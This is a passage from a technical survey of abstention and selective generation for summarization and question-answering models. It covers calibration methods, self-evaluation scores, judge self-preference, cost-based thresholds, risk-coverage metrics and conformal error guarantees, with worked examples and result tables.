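Instead of adding a judge, a developer can try to improve the summarizer's own probabilities. Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, compared seven ways of training and running T5, a general text-to-text model, on XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and Reddit TIFU. One was an ordinary fine-tuned model. The other six combine four techniques:

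- Monte Carlo dropout averages ten runs of one model.
- A deep ensemble averages ten models trained from different random seeds.
- A batch ensemble gets five members cheaply by replacing a single block of the network.
- A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with one whose uncertainty can grow with distance from the training data.

The researchers also combined SNGP with dropout and with a deep ensemble. When a method produces several predictions, the system averages the next-token probabilities at every step and generates one summary from the averages. It then ranks summaries by average log-probability per token and withholds the lowest-ranked ones.

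The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the three benchmarks and multiplied by 1,000. ECE is the average gap between mean predicted probability and accuracy across bins of outputs with similar predicted probabilities, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin.

| Method | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit TIFU | Sequence ECE × 1,000 |
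|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.83 | 41.19 | 26.14 | 1.10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 40.31 | 40.68 | 24.27 | 0.42 |
| Batch ensemble | 41.21 | 41.22 | 23.36 | 1.24 |
| SNGP | 40.79 | 41.76 | 26.08 | 1.71 |
| SNGP with dropout | 40.90 | 41.49 | 24.60 | 0.39 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.51 | 41.20 | 26.65 | 0.88 |
| SNGP with deep ensemble | 42.14 | 41.99 | 26.57 | 0.70 |

For selective generation, SNGP with dropout generally gave the best quality among the single-model methods on CNN/Daily Mail. On XSum and Reddit, it was best only when the system withheld more than 60% of summaries, which is too many for most products. Adding SNGP to a deep ensemble generally improved the quality-abstention curve on all three benchmarks.

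Two popular methods failed in places. The multi-model methods beat the single-model ones on XSum and Reddit but not on CNN/Daily Mail, where a deep ensemble's ROUGE-1 was 41.20 against 41.19 for one model. Zablotskaia and colleagues suggest that CNN/Daily Mail summaries are easier because they borrow heavily from the article. A single model is already fairly well calibrated there, and averaging ten of them can make the result underconfident. On Reddit, dropout lowered ROUGE-1 by almost two points. The paper warns against using it on hard tasks that a single model doesn't do well. (The batch ensemble did even worse on Reddit.)

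Dropout had lower ROUGE-1 than the ordinary model on every benchmark, so the paper's table doesn't support its conclusion that probabilistic methods consistently improve summaries.

Dropout also had one of the lowest calibration errors, but this result is somewhat suspect. For whole sequences, an output counts as accurate only if it matches the reference exactly, which a summary almost never does. Accuracy is therefore close to zero in every bin, and the calibration error is roughly the average probability the model assigns to a summary. Any method that lowers all the probabilities will look better calibrated, whether or not it ranks good summaries above bad ones.

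The study also tested each model on the same kind of text it was trained on, so its results are about detecting bad summaries of familiar articles and provide little evidence about unfamiliar input.

### Asking a model to judge its own output

Because a large language model can follow instructions, a developer can ask it whether its output is good. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) turns this self-evaluation into a score. It builds on evidence that such models are well calibrated when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test.

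In their method "Sample and Select", the model writes several answers y₁ to yₙ to a question x, then sees them as options A, B, C and so on. The confidence score of an answer is

log p(its letter | x, all the options).

With this method, the model must pick an answer even if all of them are wrong, and it may do so confidently. If two answers are right, the model may split the probability between them. The researchers therefore added a "None of the above" option and used −p(None of the above) as the confidence score.

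"Sample and Eval" instead presents one answer at a time and asks whether it is correct. The score is p(Yes | x, yᵢ), which doesn't depend on the other candidates, so it is easier to compare across questions. A hybrid uses the multiple-choice step to choose an answer ŷ and then scores it as

p(Yes | x, ŷ) − p(None of the above | x, all the options).

Suppose the model assigns its chosen answer a 0.8 probability of being correct, but assigns "None of the above" 0.5 in the multiple-choice step. The final score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, low enough that the system might well output "I don't know".

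The main tests used Google's PaLM-2 Large with four sampled answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and in TL;DR, the task is to summarize Reddit posts. Accuracy is the share of chosen answers that were good. Calibration-AUC is the AUROC for telling good answers from bad ones, given as a percentage.

| Score | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA Calibration-AUC | TL;DR accuracy | TL;DR Calibration-AUC |
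|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | 52.75 | 50.09 | 69.40 | 53.20 |
| Sample and Select | 58.26 | 53.17 | 70.20 | 46.65 |
| Sample and Select, with "None of the above" | 58.13 | 72.59 | 70.80 | 49.54 |
| Sample and Eval | 59.12 | 73.79 | 68.70 | 52.34 |
| Sample and Eval, showing all candidates | 59.00 | 68.78 | 70.20 | 55.19 |
| Hybrid, with "None of the above" | 58.14 | 75.34 | 70.80 | 52.05 |

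On TruthfulQA the gain is large, and in the multiple-choice method much of it comes from the "None of the above" option. But the result depends on the model, and with GPT-3 the best Calibration-AUC was 51.66, barely above chance.

On TL;DR, the task closest to the summarization tests in the rest of this literature, self-evaluation hardly helped. The hybrid ranked summaries slightly worse than average log-probability did. With 1,000 posts, the standard error is about 2 points, so most of the TL;DR scores are hard to distinguish from chance. This is partly because the labels came from a reward model that agreed with human raters only 71% of the time, and noisy labels pull every AUC towards 50. The prompt also asked whether a summary was "concise and comprehensive", which may be harder for a model to judge than whether a statement is false.

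Small or specialised models are usually worse at judging output quality. When Dinh and Niehues had models rate their own WMT translations, the ratings' correlation with an automatic quality score was 0.293 for Tower, a model trained for translation, and 0.093 for OLMo, a general 1-billion-parameter model. On the same outputs, the Sigmoid Head reached 0.468 for Tower and 0.606 for OLMo.

### Does a model favour its own work?

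*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that language models used as judges are swayed by an answer's position, length and sentiment, and that they prefer their own outputs to those of other models. Position was a minor problem in the 2023 self-evaluation study, where averaging over every order of the options changed the results very little. Self-preference seems a more direct threat to self-evaluation.

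Some of the early evidence that models favour their own answers was weak. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how a panel of outside judges ranks the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, so a judge from the same family is not independent. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the bias, which was slightly smaller when the names were visible.

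For abstention, though, a bias in a model's ratings of its own outputs does harm only if it varies from one output to the next. If a model adds 0.2 to its rating of everything it writes, the order of its outputs stays the same, and a threshold chosen on those outputs accounts for the extra 0.2.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference grew with output length on a medical benchmark and a coding benchmark, and was stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. A system that relied on such ratings might therefore show long, poor answers and withhold short, good ones. The same study tested whether judges simply give higher ratings to text that is predictable to them, which would repeat perplexity's failure with stock phrases. Self-preference persisted among the outputs with the lowest perplexity, clearly on the coding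 benchmark but only marginally on the medical one, so predictability does not fully explain it. None of these four papers measures the effect on a quality-abstention curve.

### What each signal needs

The requirements below are for computing a score. Choosing a threshold takes further data.

| Signal | Human quality ratings | Extra model | Extra work per output | Access to the generating model |
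|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | no | no | almost none | token probabilities |
| RMD | no | no | almost none | activations, a sample of training data |
| NLI | no, but needs entailment labels | yes | one judging pass | none |
| COMET, MetricX | yes | yes | one judging pass | none |
| Prism | no | yes | one scoring pass | none |
| Deep ensemble | no | nine more copies | ten models at every step | full, including training |
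| Monte Carlo dropout | no | no | ten runs at every step | full |
| SNGP | no | no | little | full, including training |
| Sigmoid Head | no | one extra layer | almost none | activations, training data |
| Self-evaluation | no | no | several sampled answers, one or two judging passes | probabilities of chosen tokens |

The "None" entries in the last column matter most to developers who pay to use someone else's model. NLI and COMET need only the source and the output. Self-evaluation needs less access than RMD, but some services did not provide even that in 2023. GPT-3's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, which ruled out the "None of the above" score. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 interfaces returned no probabilities.

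An NLI model is probably the cheapest sensible addition to perplexity and output RMD for a publisher running its own fine-tuned summarizer, because it gave the best τ of any single score on BBC articles, where output RMD was close to useless.

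## How is the abstention threshold set, and what does abstaining cost?

The scores described so far rank outputs from more to less trustworthy. To abstain, a system also needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm a bad output does and how much users lose when they get nothing.

Chow's work on character recognition supplied the basic rule. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits a later paper of Chow's, from 1970, with deriving the optimal trade-off between errors and rejections. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, restate the rule for modern systems. Give every possible mistake a cost, and give abstaining a fixed cost γ. The system should abstain when

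expected cost of answering > γ.

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the expected loss from answering is the probability of being wrong. If abstaining has a loss of γ = 0.2, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

The same threshold can be written as a scoring system. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − τ, an error loses τ, and abstaining scores zero. At τ = 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.2 and an error loses 0.8, so four correct answers offset one error. A system whose answers are right less than 80% of the time would score higher by always abstaining.

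Errors can also have different costs. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a correct answer a value of +1, an error a value of −L, and an unnecessary refusal a value of −C. If p is the probability of a correct answer, answering has an expected value of p − (1 − p)L. This is at least as good as refusing when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a refusal loses C = 2 points. If an error loses 5 points, the system should answer when its probability of being correct, p, is at least 0.5. If an error loses 20 points, p should be at least 0.86. If a refusal loses nothing, the threshold for a 5-point error rises to 0.83. If an error loses no more than a refusal, the system should always answer.

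### A worked quality-abstention curve

The loss from showing a summary can be 1 minus its quality. Suppose a service receives equal numbers of BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. In the human ratings that Ren and colleagues collected, summaries of these four types average 0.698, 0.624, 0.450 and 0.376 respectively. The service withholds summaries one type at a time, starting with the lowest rated.

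The total cost per document is

coverage × average loss of the summaries shown + γ × abstention rate.

| Types withheld | Abstention rate | Average quality shown | Cost at γ = 0.35 | Cost at γ = 0.5 | Cost at γ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.537 | 0.463 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| Chat | 25% | 0.591 | 0.395 | 0.432 | 0.470 |
| Chat and Reddit | 50% | 0.661 | 0.345 | 0.420 | 0.495 |
| All except BBC | 75% | 0.698 | 0.338 | 0.451 | 0.563 |

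The first three columns give a rough quality-abstention curve. Average quality keeps rising as more summaries are withheld, so a developer who looked only at that average would show only the BBC summaries. But the last step halves the number of summaries shown and raises the average rating by only 0.037. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries it discards have an average rating of 0.624, well above the service's starting average of 0.537.

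The cost columns show when that step is worthwhile. At γ = 0.35, the service should show only the BBC summaries. At γ = 0.5 it should also show the CNN and Daily Mail summaries but withhold the rest, and at γ = 0.65 it should show everything. This is Chow's rule applied to whole datasets, because each type is withheld when its average loss exceeds γ. The average loss for CNN and Daily Mail is 0.376, so those summaries are withheld at 0.35 but not at 0.5.

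A developer can set a real threshold in much the same way. The developer scores a calibration set of outputs with known quality, computes the total penalty at each possible threshold, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. This calibration is needed because RMD and perplexity are not probabilities of error, so the system cannot compare them with γ directly. Other methods choose a threshold to meet a target error rate with a statistical guarantee. The calibration set needs roughly the same mixture of inputs as the service will receive. The developer has to choose γ by making a judgement about users, such as how much trouble it is for them to read the article themselves.

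### What the measured curves show

Ren and colleagues plotted curves for individual outputs, so a good chat summary could be kept after a bad BBC one was removed. Their combined scores gave the highest average quality at almost every abstention rate, for both summarization and translation. The rank sum of perplexity and output RMD removed Reddit and chat summaries first. It kept most of the CNN, Daily Mail and BBC summaries until the abstention rate passed 30%, and it kept the BBC summaries longest.

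For summaries, the OOD score used on its own beat perplexity and entailment at almost every abstention rate. For translations, it beat perplexity only at abstention rates above 65%. Few products could withhold two translations out of three, so a translation service that could use only one of these scores would usually do better with perplexity.

The area under a quality-abstention curve condenses it into one number, with higher values being better.

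| Score | Summaries, human rating | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Translations, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.221 | 0.627 |
| Input RMD | 0.466 | 0.214 | 0.623 |
| Output RMD | 0.474 | 0.221 | 0.618 |
| Output binary logits | 0.441 | 0.207 | 0.608 |
| Entailment | 0.469 | 0.207 | – |
| COMET | – | – | 0.644 |
| Perplexity and output RMD, rank sum | 0.478 | 0.228 | 0.646 |
| Linear regression | 0.481 | 0.229 | 0.645 |
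| *Average quality with nothing withheld* | *0.537* | *0.263* | *0.636* |

The last row, calculated from the dataset averages, shows that the areas for human ratings cannot cover the full range of abstention rates. Withholding summaries at random leaves average quality unchanged, so a random score should have an area of about 0.537 over the full range, and a useful score should have a larger one. All the areas for human ratings are smaller than 0.537. If the curves stopped at 80% abstention, for instance, random withholding would have an area of 0.430, and the regression's 0.481 would correspond to an average quality of 0.601.

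The areas can still rank the scores if all the curves cover the same range, but their absolute values mean little. The gap of 0.023 between perplexity and the regression is a little over a tenth of a point on the raters' five-point scale, or somewhat more if the range was narrow. The ranking also depends on the measure of quality. Entailment ranks above perplexity under human ratings of the summaries but below it under ROUGE-1.

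Each human-rating curve is also least certain at its right-hand end. The raters judged 400 summaries, so the average at 90% abstention comes from just 40.

### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Most services receive far fewer unfamiliar inputs than these equal mixtures contain. Suppose 200 of 10,000 documents come from CNN or the Daily Mail and the rest resemble the BBC training articles. If the developer sets the threshold to accept 95% of in-domain articles, the detector wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 in-domain articles, or 490.

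AP-OOD, the attention-based detector, had an FPR95 of 12.88% on these articles when Hofmann and colleagues scored the inputs without auxiliary data. At that rate, it would catch about 174 of the 200, but only about a quarter of its 664 flags would be correct.

| Detector | Unfamiliar documents in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 200 | 16 | 490 | 3% |
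| Deep SVDD | 200 | 52 | 490 | 10% |
| AP-OOD | 200 | 174 | 490 | 26% |
| One that catches everything | 200 | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| AP-OOD | 2,000 | 1,742 | 400 | 81% |

At this threshold, 71% of flags would be false alarms even if the detector caught every unfamiliar document, because familiar documents far outnumber unfamiliar ones. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but might also miss more unfamiliar documents. AUROC and FPR95 don't reveal this problem because they don't depend on the share of unfamiliar documents.

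Withholding all the flagged summaries would also do little for quality. If the 490 false alarms are typical BBC articles, average quality rises from 0.697 to 0.698, and users lose 6.6% of their summaries. If the 200 documents were chat dialogues instead, and the system caught all of them, the average would rise by only 0.006. A filter could still be worthwhile if the worst summaries do serious harm, which these averages hide. But when three out of four flags are wrong, a warning label or a second check may be better than withholding the summary.

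### Better ways to score a system that abstains

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, show how a single number can mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those answers right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Of all questions, the first answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, compared with 8% and 72% for the second. Abstentions count as errors in overall accuracy but as successes in the overall rate of wrong answers. Neither number shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

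Zhang and colleagues therefore compare error rates at the same coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers shown. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage and is the counterpart of a quality-abstention curve.

The usual summary is the area under this curve, or AURC, for which lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for N outputs:

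AURC = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ, for i = 1 to N,

where Rᵢ is the error rate among the i most confident outputs. Suppose a system produces four outputs and one is wrong. If the wrong one is the most confident, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average is 0.52. If it is the least confident, they are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the average is 0.06.

Penalising confident errors more makes sense, but the formula takes this to an extreme. With 1,000 outputs, an error in the most confident one counts about 7,500 times as much as an error in the least confident. Much of the area therefore depends on the error rate when the system withholds nearly everything. A developer who will never withhold more than 20% of outputs needs to know the error rate near that point. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage as well as the area.

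AURC also mixes answer quality with ranking quality, since a model that makes many mistakes has a large area even if it ranks its outputs perfectly. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses two other measures. Excess AURC compares the area with that of an ideal ranking, which withholds every wrong answer before any right one. Target calibration error is the average gap between a developer's target error rate and the system's actual one. If a threshold tuned for 5% errors produces 9%, the gap is 4 percentage points.

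Estienne and colleagues object that AURC doesn't measure whether confidence values match the probability that an answer is correct. Suppose one system gives two answers accurate confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and another gives the same answers 0.99 and 0.95. Both rank the answers identically, so their AURC is the same. But under a rule that requires 80% confidence, only the first system withholds the lower-confidence answer.

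Their own measure, ECUAS, averages the cost of following Chow's rule over many values of γ. One version gives extra weight to small values. For open-ended questions, an answer with stated uncertainty u (1 minus its confidence) then costs

u if the answer is right, and u − log u if it is wrong.

A wrong answer at 80% confidence costs 1.81, and one at 99% costs 4.62. Right answers at those levels cost 0.20 and 0.01.

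Estienne and colleagues compared AURC and ECUAS on 455 trivia questions, marking the answers by hand because automatic marking was often wrong. They obtained confidence scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite either from its token probabilities or by asking it to state a number. AURC was almost the same for token probabilities and stated confidence (0.025 and 0.024), but ECUAS differed clearly (0.272 and 0.462). They acknowledge that ECUAS may not suit users who choose a threshold empirically and don't need interpretable probabilities, a group that includes anyone using RMD or a rank sum.

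None of these measures accounts for some errors being worse than others unless someone assigns the errors different penalties. Lei and colleagues did this for 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse because they lack information or rest on a false premise. Language models judged four questions at a time and picked those on which a failure would do the most and the least harm. The researchers turned these choices into a penalty for each question, set the penalty for an unnecessary refusal at 2, and scored 20 models from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best).

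| Model | Utility score | Correct answers to answerable questions | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 61.7% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.820 | 60.6% | 90.4% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.748 | 60.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75.0% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of any model tested, but it also answered many that it should have refused. Similarly, extended reasoning raised MiMo V2.5's correct answers to 73.7% but lowered its correct refusals to 57.6%, and its utility score fell to 0.691. These results depend on the judges' estimates of harm and on the high share of questions that call for refusal. If most questions were answerable, GPT-5.6 Sol would score much better.

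### Should a model learn when to abstain?

A developer can also train the model itself to decline questions. Such a model may perform well, but its abstention rate is hard to change after training, which is a problem if the relative harm of wrong answers and abstentions changes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the training is worth that loss of control.

They split the risk at coverage c into parts:

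risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate with no abstention, and G_dis is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. G_ans is the net reduction in errors from better answers, as a share of the questions answered. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 20 answers, 15 of them wrong. Then r₀ = 0.4, c = 0.8 and G_dis = 0.75. If its answers haven't changed, G_ans = 0 and the risk is 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.31, which matches the 25 errors left among 80 answers.

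TruthRL trains models to abstain. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. The figure was 59.5% for an ordinary threshold on token probabilities and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers vary in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and applied a threshold afterwards, using a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. The improvement over TruthRL was modest. At the same coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower, and the new method did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It also lets a developer change the threshold without retraining the model, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely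 changed its coverage.

### Who loses their output?

Abstention affects some users more than others. In Ren and colleagues' summarization test, the system abstained first on Reddit stories and chat dialogues. In translation, it abstained first on the Koran, subtitles and noisy Reddit comments, and last on legal text and in-domain sentences. This order broadly follows average output quality, so the system was mostly abstaining on the right kinds of text.

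Some people would still lose a good output because similar texts tend to produce bad ones. The rank sum only weakly predicts which Reddit summaries are good, so it does little to keep good ones from being withheld.

The same mechanism could affect speakers of a dialect or language that is rare in the training data. Their text would tend to look unfamiliar, so a system that filters by OOD score could abstain even when its output was good. Ren and colleagues' datasets differ mainly in subject and style, so their curves don't measure how large this effect would be for any group of speakers.

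An overall false-alarm rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose 10% of a service's acceptable inputs are in a regional dialect, and the system wrongly rejects 23% of those and 3% of the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate is 5%, as the developer intended, but dialect speakers lose acceptable outputs more than seven times as often as other users. Developers can check for this by measuring coverage and quality separately for each group. If the gap is large, they can adjust the threshold or collect more training data.

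### Stopping partway through

A system can also show part of an output, for example by stopping generation when an error becomes likely. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with a selection function g. Before the system shows each new token, g takes the text so far and returns 1 to continue or 0 to stop. At the first 0, the system withholds the new token and stops generating.

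Token coverage is the average fraction of each response that users see. Ordinary coverage counts only complete responses. Each response's loss is the sum of the losses on its shown tokens, divided by the response's full length. Selective risk is the average of these response losses divided by token coverage.

Suppose a system writes two ten-token summaries. It shows all of one and stops the other after four tokens. Token coverage is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, but ordinary coverage is 0.5. If each visible part contains one wrong token, the selective risk is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The system also saves computation by not generating some of the tokens it withholds.

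Stopping early could prevent the errors that follow from a first mistake, but it can also cause a new kind of harm that a token-level measure misses. For example, "The drug is safe for adults but not for children" becomes dangerous if the system stops after "adults". Every visible token is correct, so the measured risk is zero. Stopping only at the end of a sentence would avoid this particular problem.

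### Making claims less specific

A model can also keep a doubtful claim but make it vaguer. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call this selective abstraction. If a model is unsure of the day Amelia Earhart was born, it can give the month or the year instead.

The method splits a response into short, separate claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For each claim rated below the threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version rated above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none. The model then combines the remaining claims into new text.

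In this setting, risk is the share of claims that a fact-checking program cannot support from Wikipedia, and coverage is the share of information that remains. Goren and colleagues measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

I = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type).

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" carries 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information, and deleting the claim keeps none.

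Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 requests for biographies (FactScore) and 76 questions on other subjects (LongFact). The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, averaged over the models. Each comparison uses only the range of coverage that both methods reach, so the figure for selective abstraction differs between comparisons.

| Alternative | Test | Alternative's AURC | Selective abstraction's AURC |
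|---|---|---|---|
| Delete doubtful claims | FactScore | 47.19 | 38.50 |
| Delete doubtful claims | LongFact | 25.77 | 22.13 |
| Ask the model to revise doubtful claims | FactScore | 16.67 | 15.42 |
| Ask the model to revise doubtful claims | LongFact | 5.97 | 5.45 |

Selective abstraction beat deletion with every model on both tests. The biggest improvement was with GPT-5.2 on biographies, where AURC fell from 11.64 to 7.49. Selective abstraction had a smaller advantage over asking the model to revise each doubtful claim, and with one model, gpt-oss-120b, revision did very slightly better on biographies. Most of the benefit over deletion may therefore come from rewriting claims instead of removing them, and less of it from using an ordered series of vaguer versions.

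The method still depends on the model correctly identifying its doubtful claims, and the extra steps take about as long as longer reasoning would. A vaguer answer can also omit the detail a user needed, although human and automatic judges generally preferred the edited responses to the originals.

Goren and colleagues say that summarization would need its own definitions of risk and coverage. A summary has to be faithful to its article, so a claim can be true according to Wikipedia and still not belong in the summary. Selective abstraction might help with a summary that has one doubtful date or name, but it could not improve "All images are copyrighted", which contains nothing about the article to preserve.

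## Can abstention carry an error guarantee when the inputs shift?

The threshold with the lowest total penalty on a calibration set can still let through more errors than a developer expects, because the set is finite and later inputs may not resemble it. Some methods instead choose a threshold that provably keeps the error rate below a stated limit. The proofs work with any score, including perplexity, RMD or a rank sum of the two, but in their basic form they assume that the inputs don't shift.

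### Turning a score into a threshold with a bound

Suppose people have marked each output in the calibration set as acceptable or bad. Of these outputs, n pass a candidate threshold and would be shown, and k of those n are bad. The observed error rate k/n is an estimate, and the true rate could be higher if the calibration set happened to be easy.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, therefore replace k/n with an upper bound that the true rate exceeds with a probability of at most δ. They offer two bounds. The Hoeffding bound is

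k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer bad outputs among n is exactly δ. The system uses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit, and if no threshold qualifies, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

Suppose the limit is 10%, δ is 5%, and the calibration set has 500 outputs. With one threshold, the system shows 200 of them, including 10 bad ones. With a stricter threshold, it shows 150, including 4 bad ones.

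| Shown | Bad | Thresholds tried | Observed error | Hoeffding bound | Clopper-Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 5.0% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 5.0% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| 150 | 4 | 20 | 2.7% | 16.8% | 8.8% |

If the developer had fixed the first threshold in advance, the Clopper-Pearson bound of 8.3% would be low enough. But a developer who tries 20 thresholds has 20 chances to find one that looks good by luck. The standard correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, which leaves 0.25% for each. With this correction, the first threshold fails and the system has to use the stricter one, which lowers coverage from 40% to 30%.

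The developer must also fix the list of thresholds before looking at the labels. Dong and Shinnou's theorem includes both conditions, but their printed algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and does not divide δ. A developer who copied that algorithm would not get the theorem's guarantee.

The Hoeffding bound is looser here because it adds the same margin whatever the observed error rate. But it works for graded losses between 0 and 1, while Clopper-Pearson needs yes-or-no labels. Low error limits require many labels with either bound. Even if none of the shown outputs is bad, Clopper-Pearson needs 29 labels to establish an error rate below 10% and 299 to establish one below 1%.

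### Which error rate does the guarantee cover?

If a system receives 1,000 inputs and shows 100 outputs, 30 of which are bad, the error rate is 30% among shown outputs but 3% over all inputs. A person reading one of the outputs faces the 30% rate. A guarantee about the 3% rate may suit an operator who must keep total harm under a fixed limit, but a system can satisfy it by showing very few outputs, even if a large share of them are bad.

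Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit the error over all inputs. If k is the number of bad outputs shown across n calibration inputs, one version of their method picks the loosest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. With 99 calibration inputs and a limit of 5%, the system may show at most 4 bad outputs on the calibration set.

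The margin is small because this version guarantees the error rate only in expectation, meaning on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A 5% guarantee would hold even if half of those sets led to a true error rate of 2% and the other half to 8%. But the developer has only one calibration set, and it might be one that leads to 8%. A high-probability guarantee, like Dong and Shinnou's, limits how often the calibration set leads to a rate above α. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested both kinds and found little difference in practice, except that one high-probability bound made the system abstain far more.

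Their simple rule works because a stricter threshold can never increase the error over all inputs. It can, however, increase the error among shown outputs. If a system shows four outputs and one is bad, the rate is 25%, but if a stricter threshold removes one of the good outputs, the rate rises to 33%. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, say this is why their own method's guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that it holds as the calibration set grows indefinitely. With an error limit of 15%, their method's average error was 14.3% on one set of questions and 13.8% on another. It kept 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points more answers, respectively, than a method using a Hoeffding bound.

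### Judging whether generated text is correct

All these methods need a label for every calibration output, and an exact match with a reference is too strict a test for generated text.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer. For example, "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton" counts as correct although the reference calls him Thomas Andrew Felton. Their selective system showed this answer, whereas one calibrated by exact match withheld it. However, an answer that contains the reference fact and adds a false one can also count as correct, which matters more for long texts than for short answers.

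People labelled entailment for 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B, a smaller open model. To reduce human labelling, Lee and colleagues also used an entailment model to label further answers, and they included its estimated mistakes in the error bound. They limited the error rate among shown answers to 25%, with a δ of 2%. The system showed 73% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, with an error rate of 15.9%, and 32% of Alpaca-7B's, with an error rate of 6.9%. Both rates were within the limit, but Alpaca-7B's was so far below it that the system must have withheld many answers unnecessarily.

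The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score, but coverage does. The method could not certify the 25% limit for either model when answer probability was the only score, but it could when the score was agreement among several sampled answers. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) extends the approach to code, replacing the entailment check with running automatically generated tests.

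Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also used agreement, counting how many of ten extra answers from Gemini Pro matched the first. On reasoning questions that sometimes led to long answers, with a 10% limit and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on about 11% of questions when it used this score. With log-probability, it abstained on 22% and had a slightly higher error rate. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

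Their labels came from an automatic judge, which introduces another source of error. For the reasoning questions, Gemini Pro rated how similar each answer was to the reference. After checking 100 of its judgements by hand, the researchers concluded that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. One of the limits they tested was 5%, so the true error rate under that limit could be as high as 10%.

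*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) comes closest to summarization, with a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The model has an encoder and a decoder, like the summarizers and translators in this literature, but its encoder reads an image. A report counts as acceptable if it agrees with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings, which another model extracts.

Their method first trains a small model on labelled outputs to predict which ones are acceptable. For each new output it then computes

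p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs with an equal or higher predicted quality) / (n + 1).

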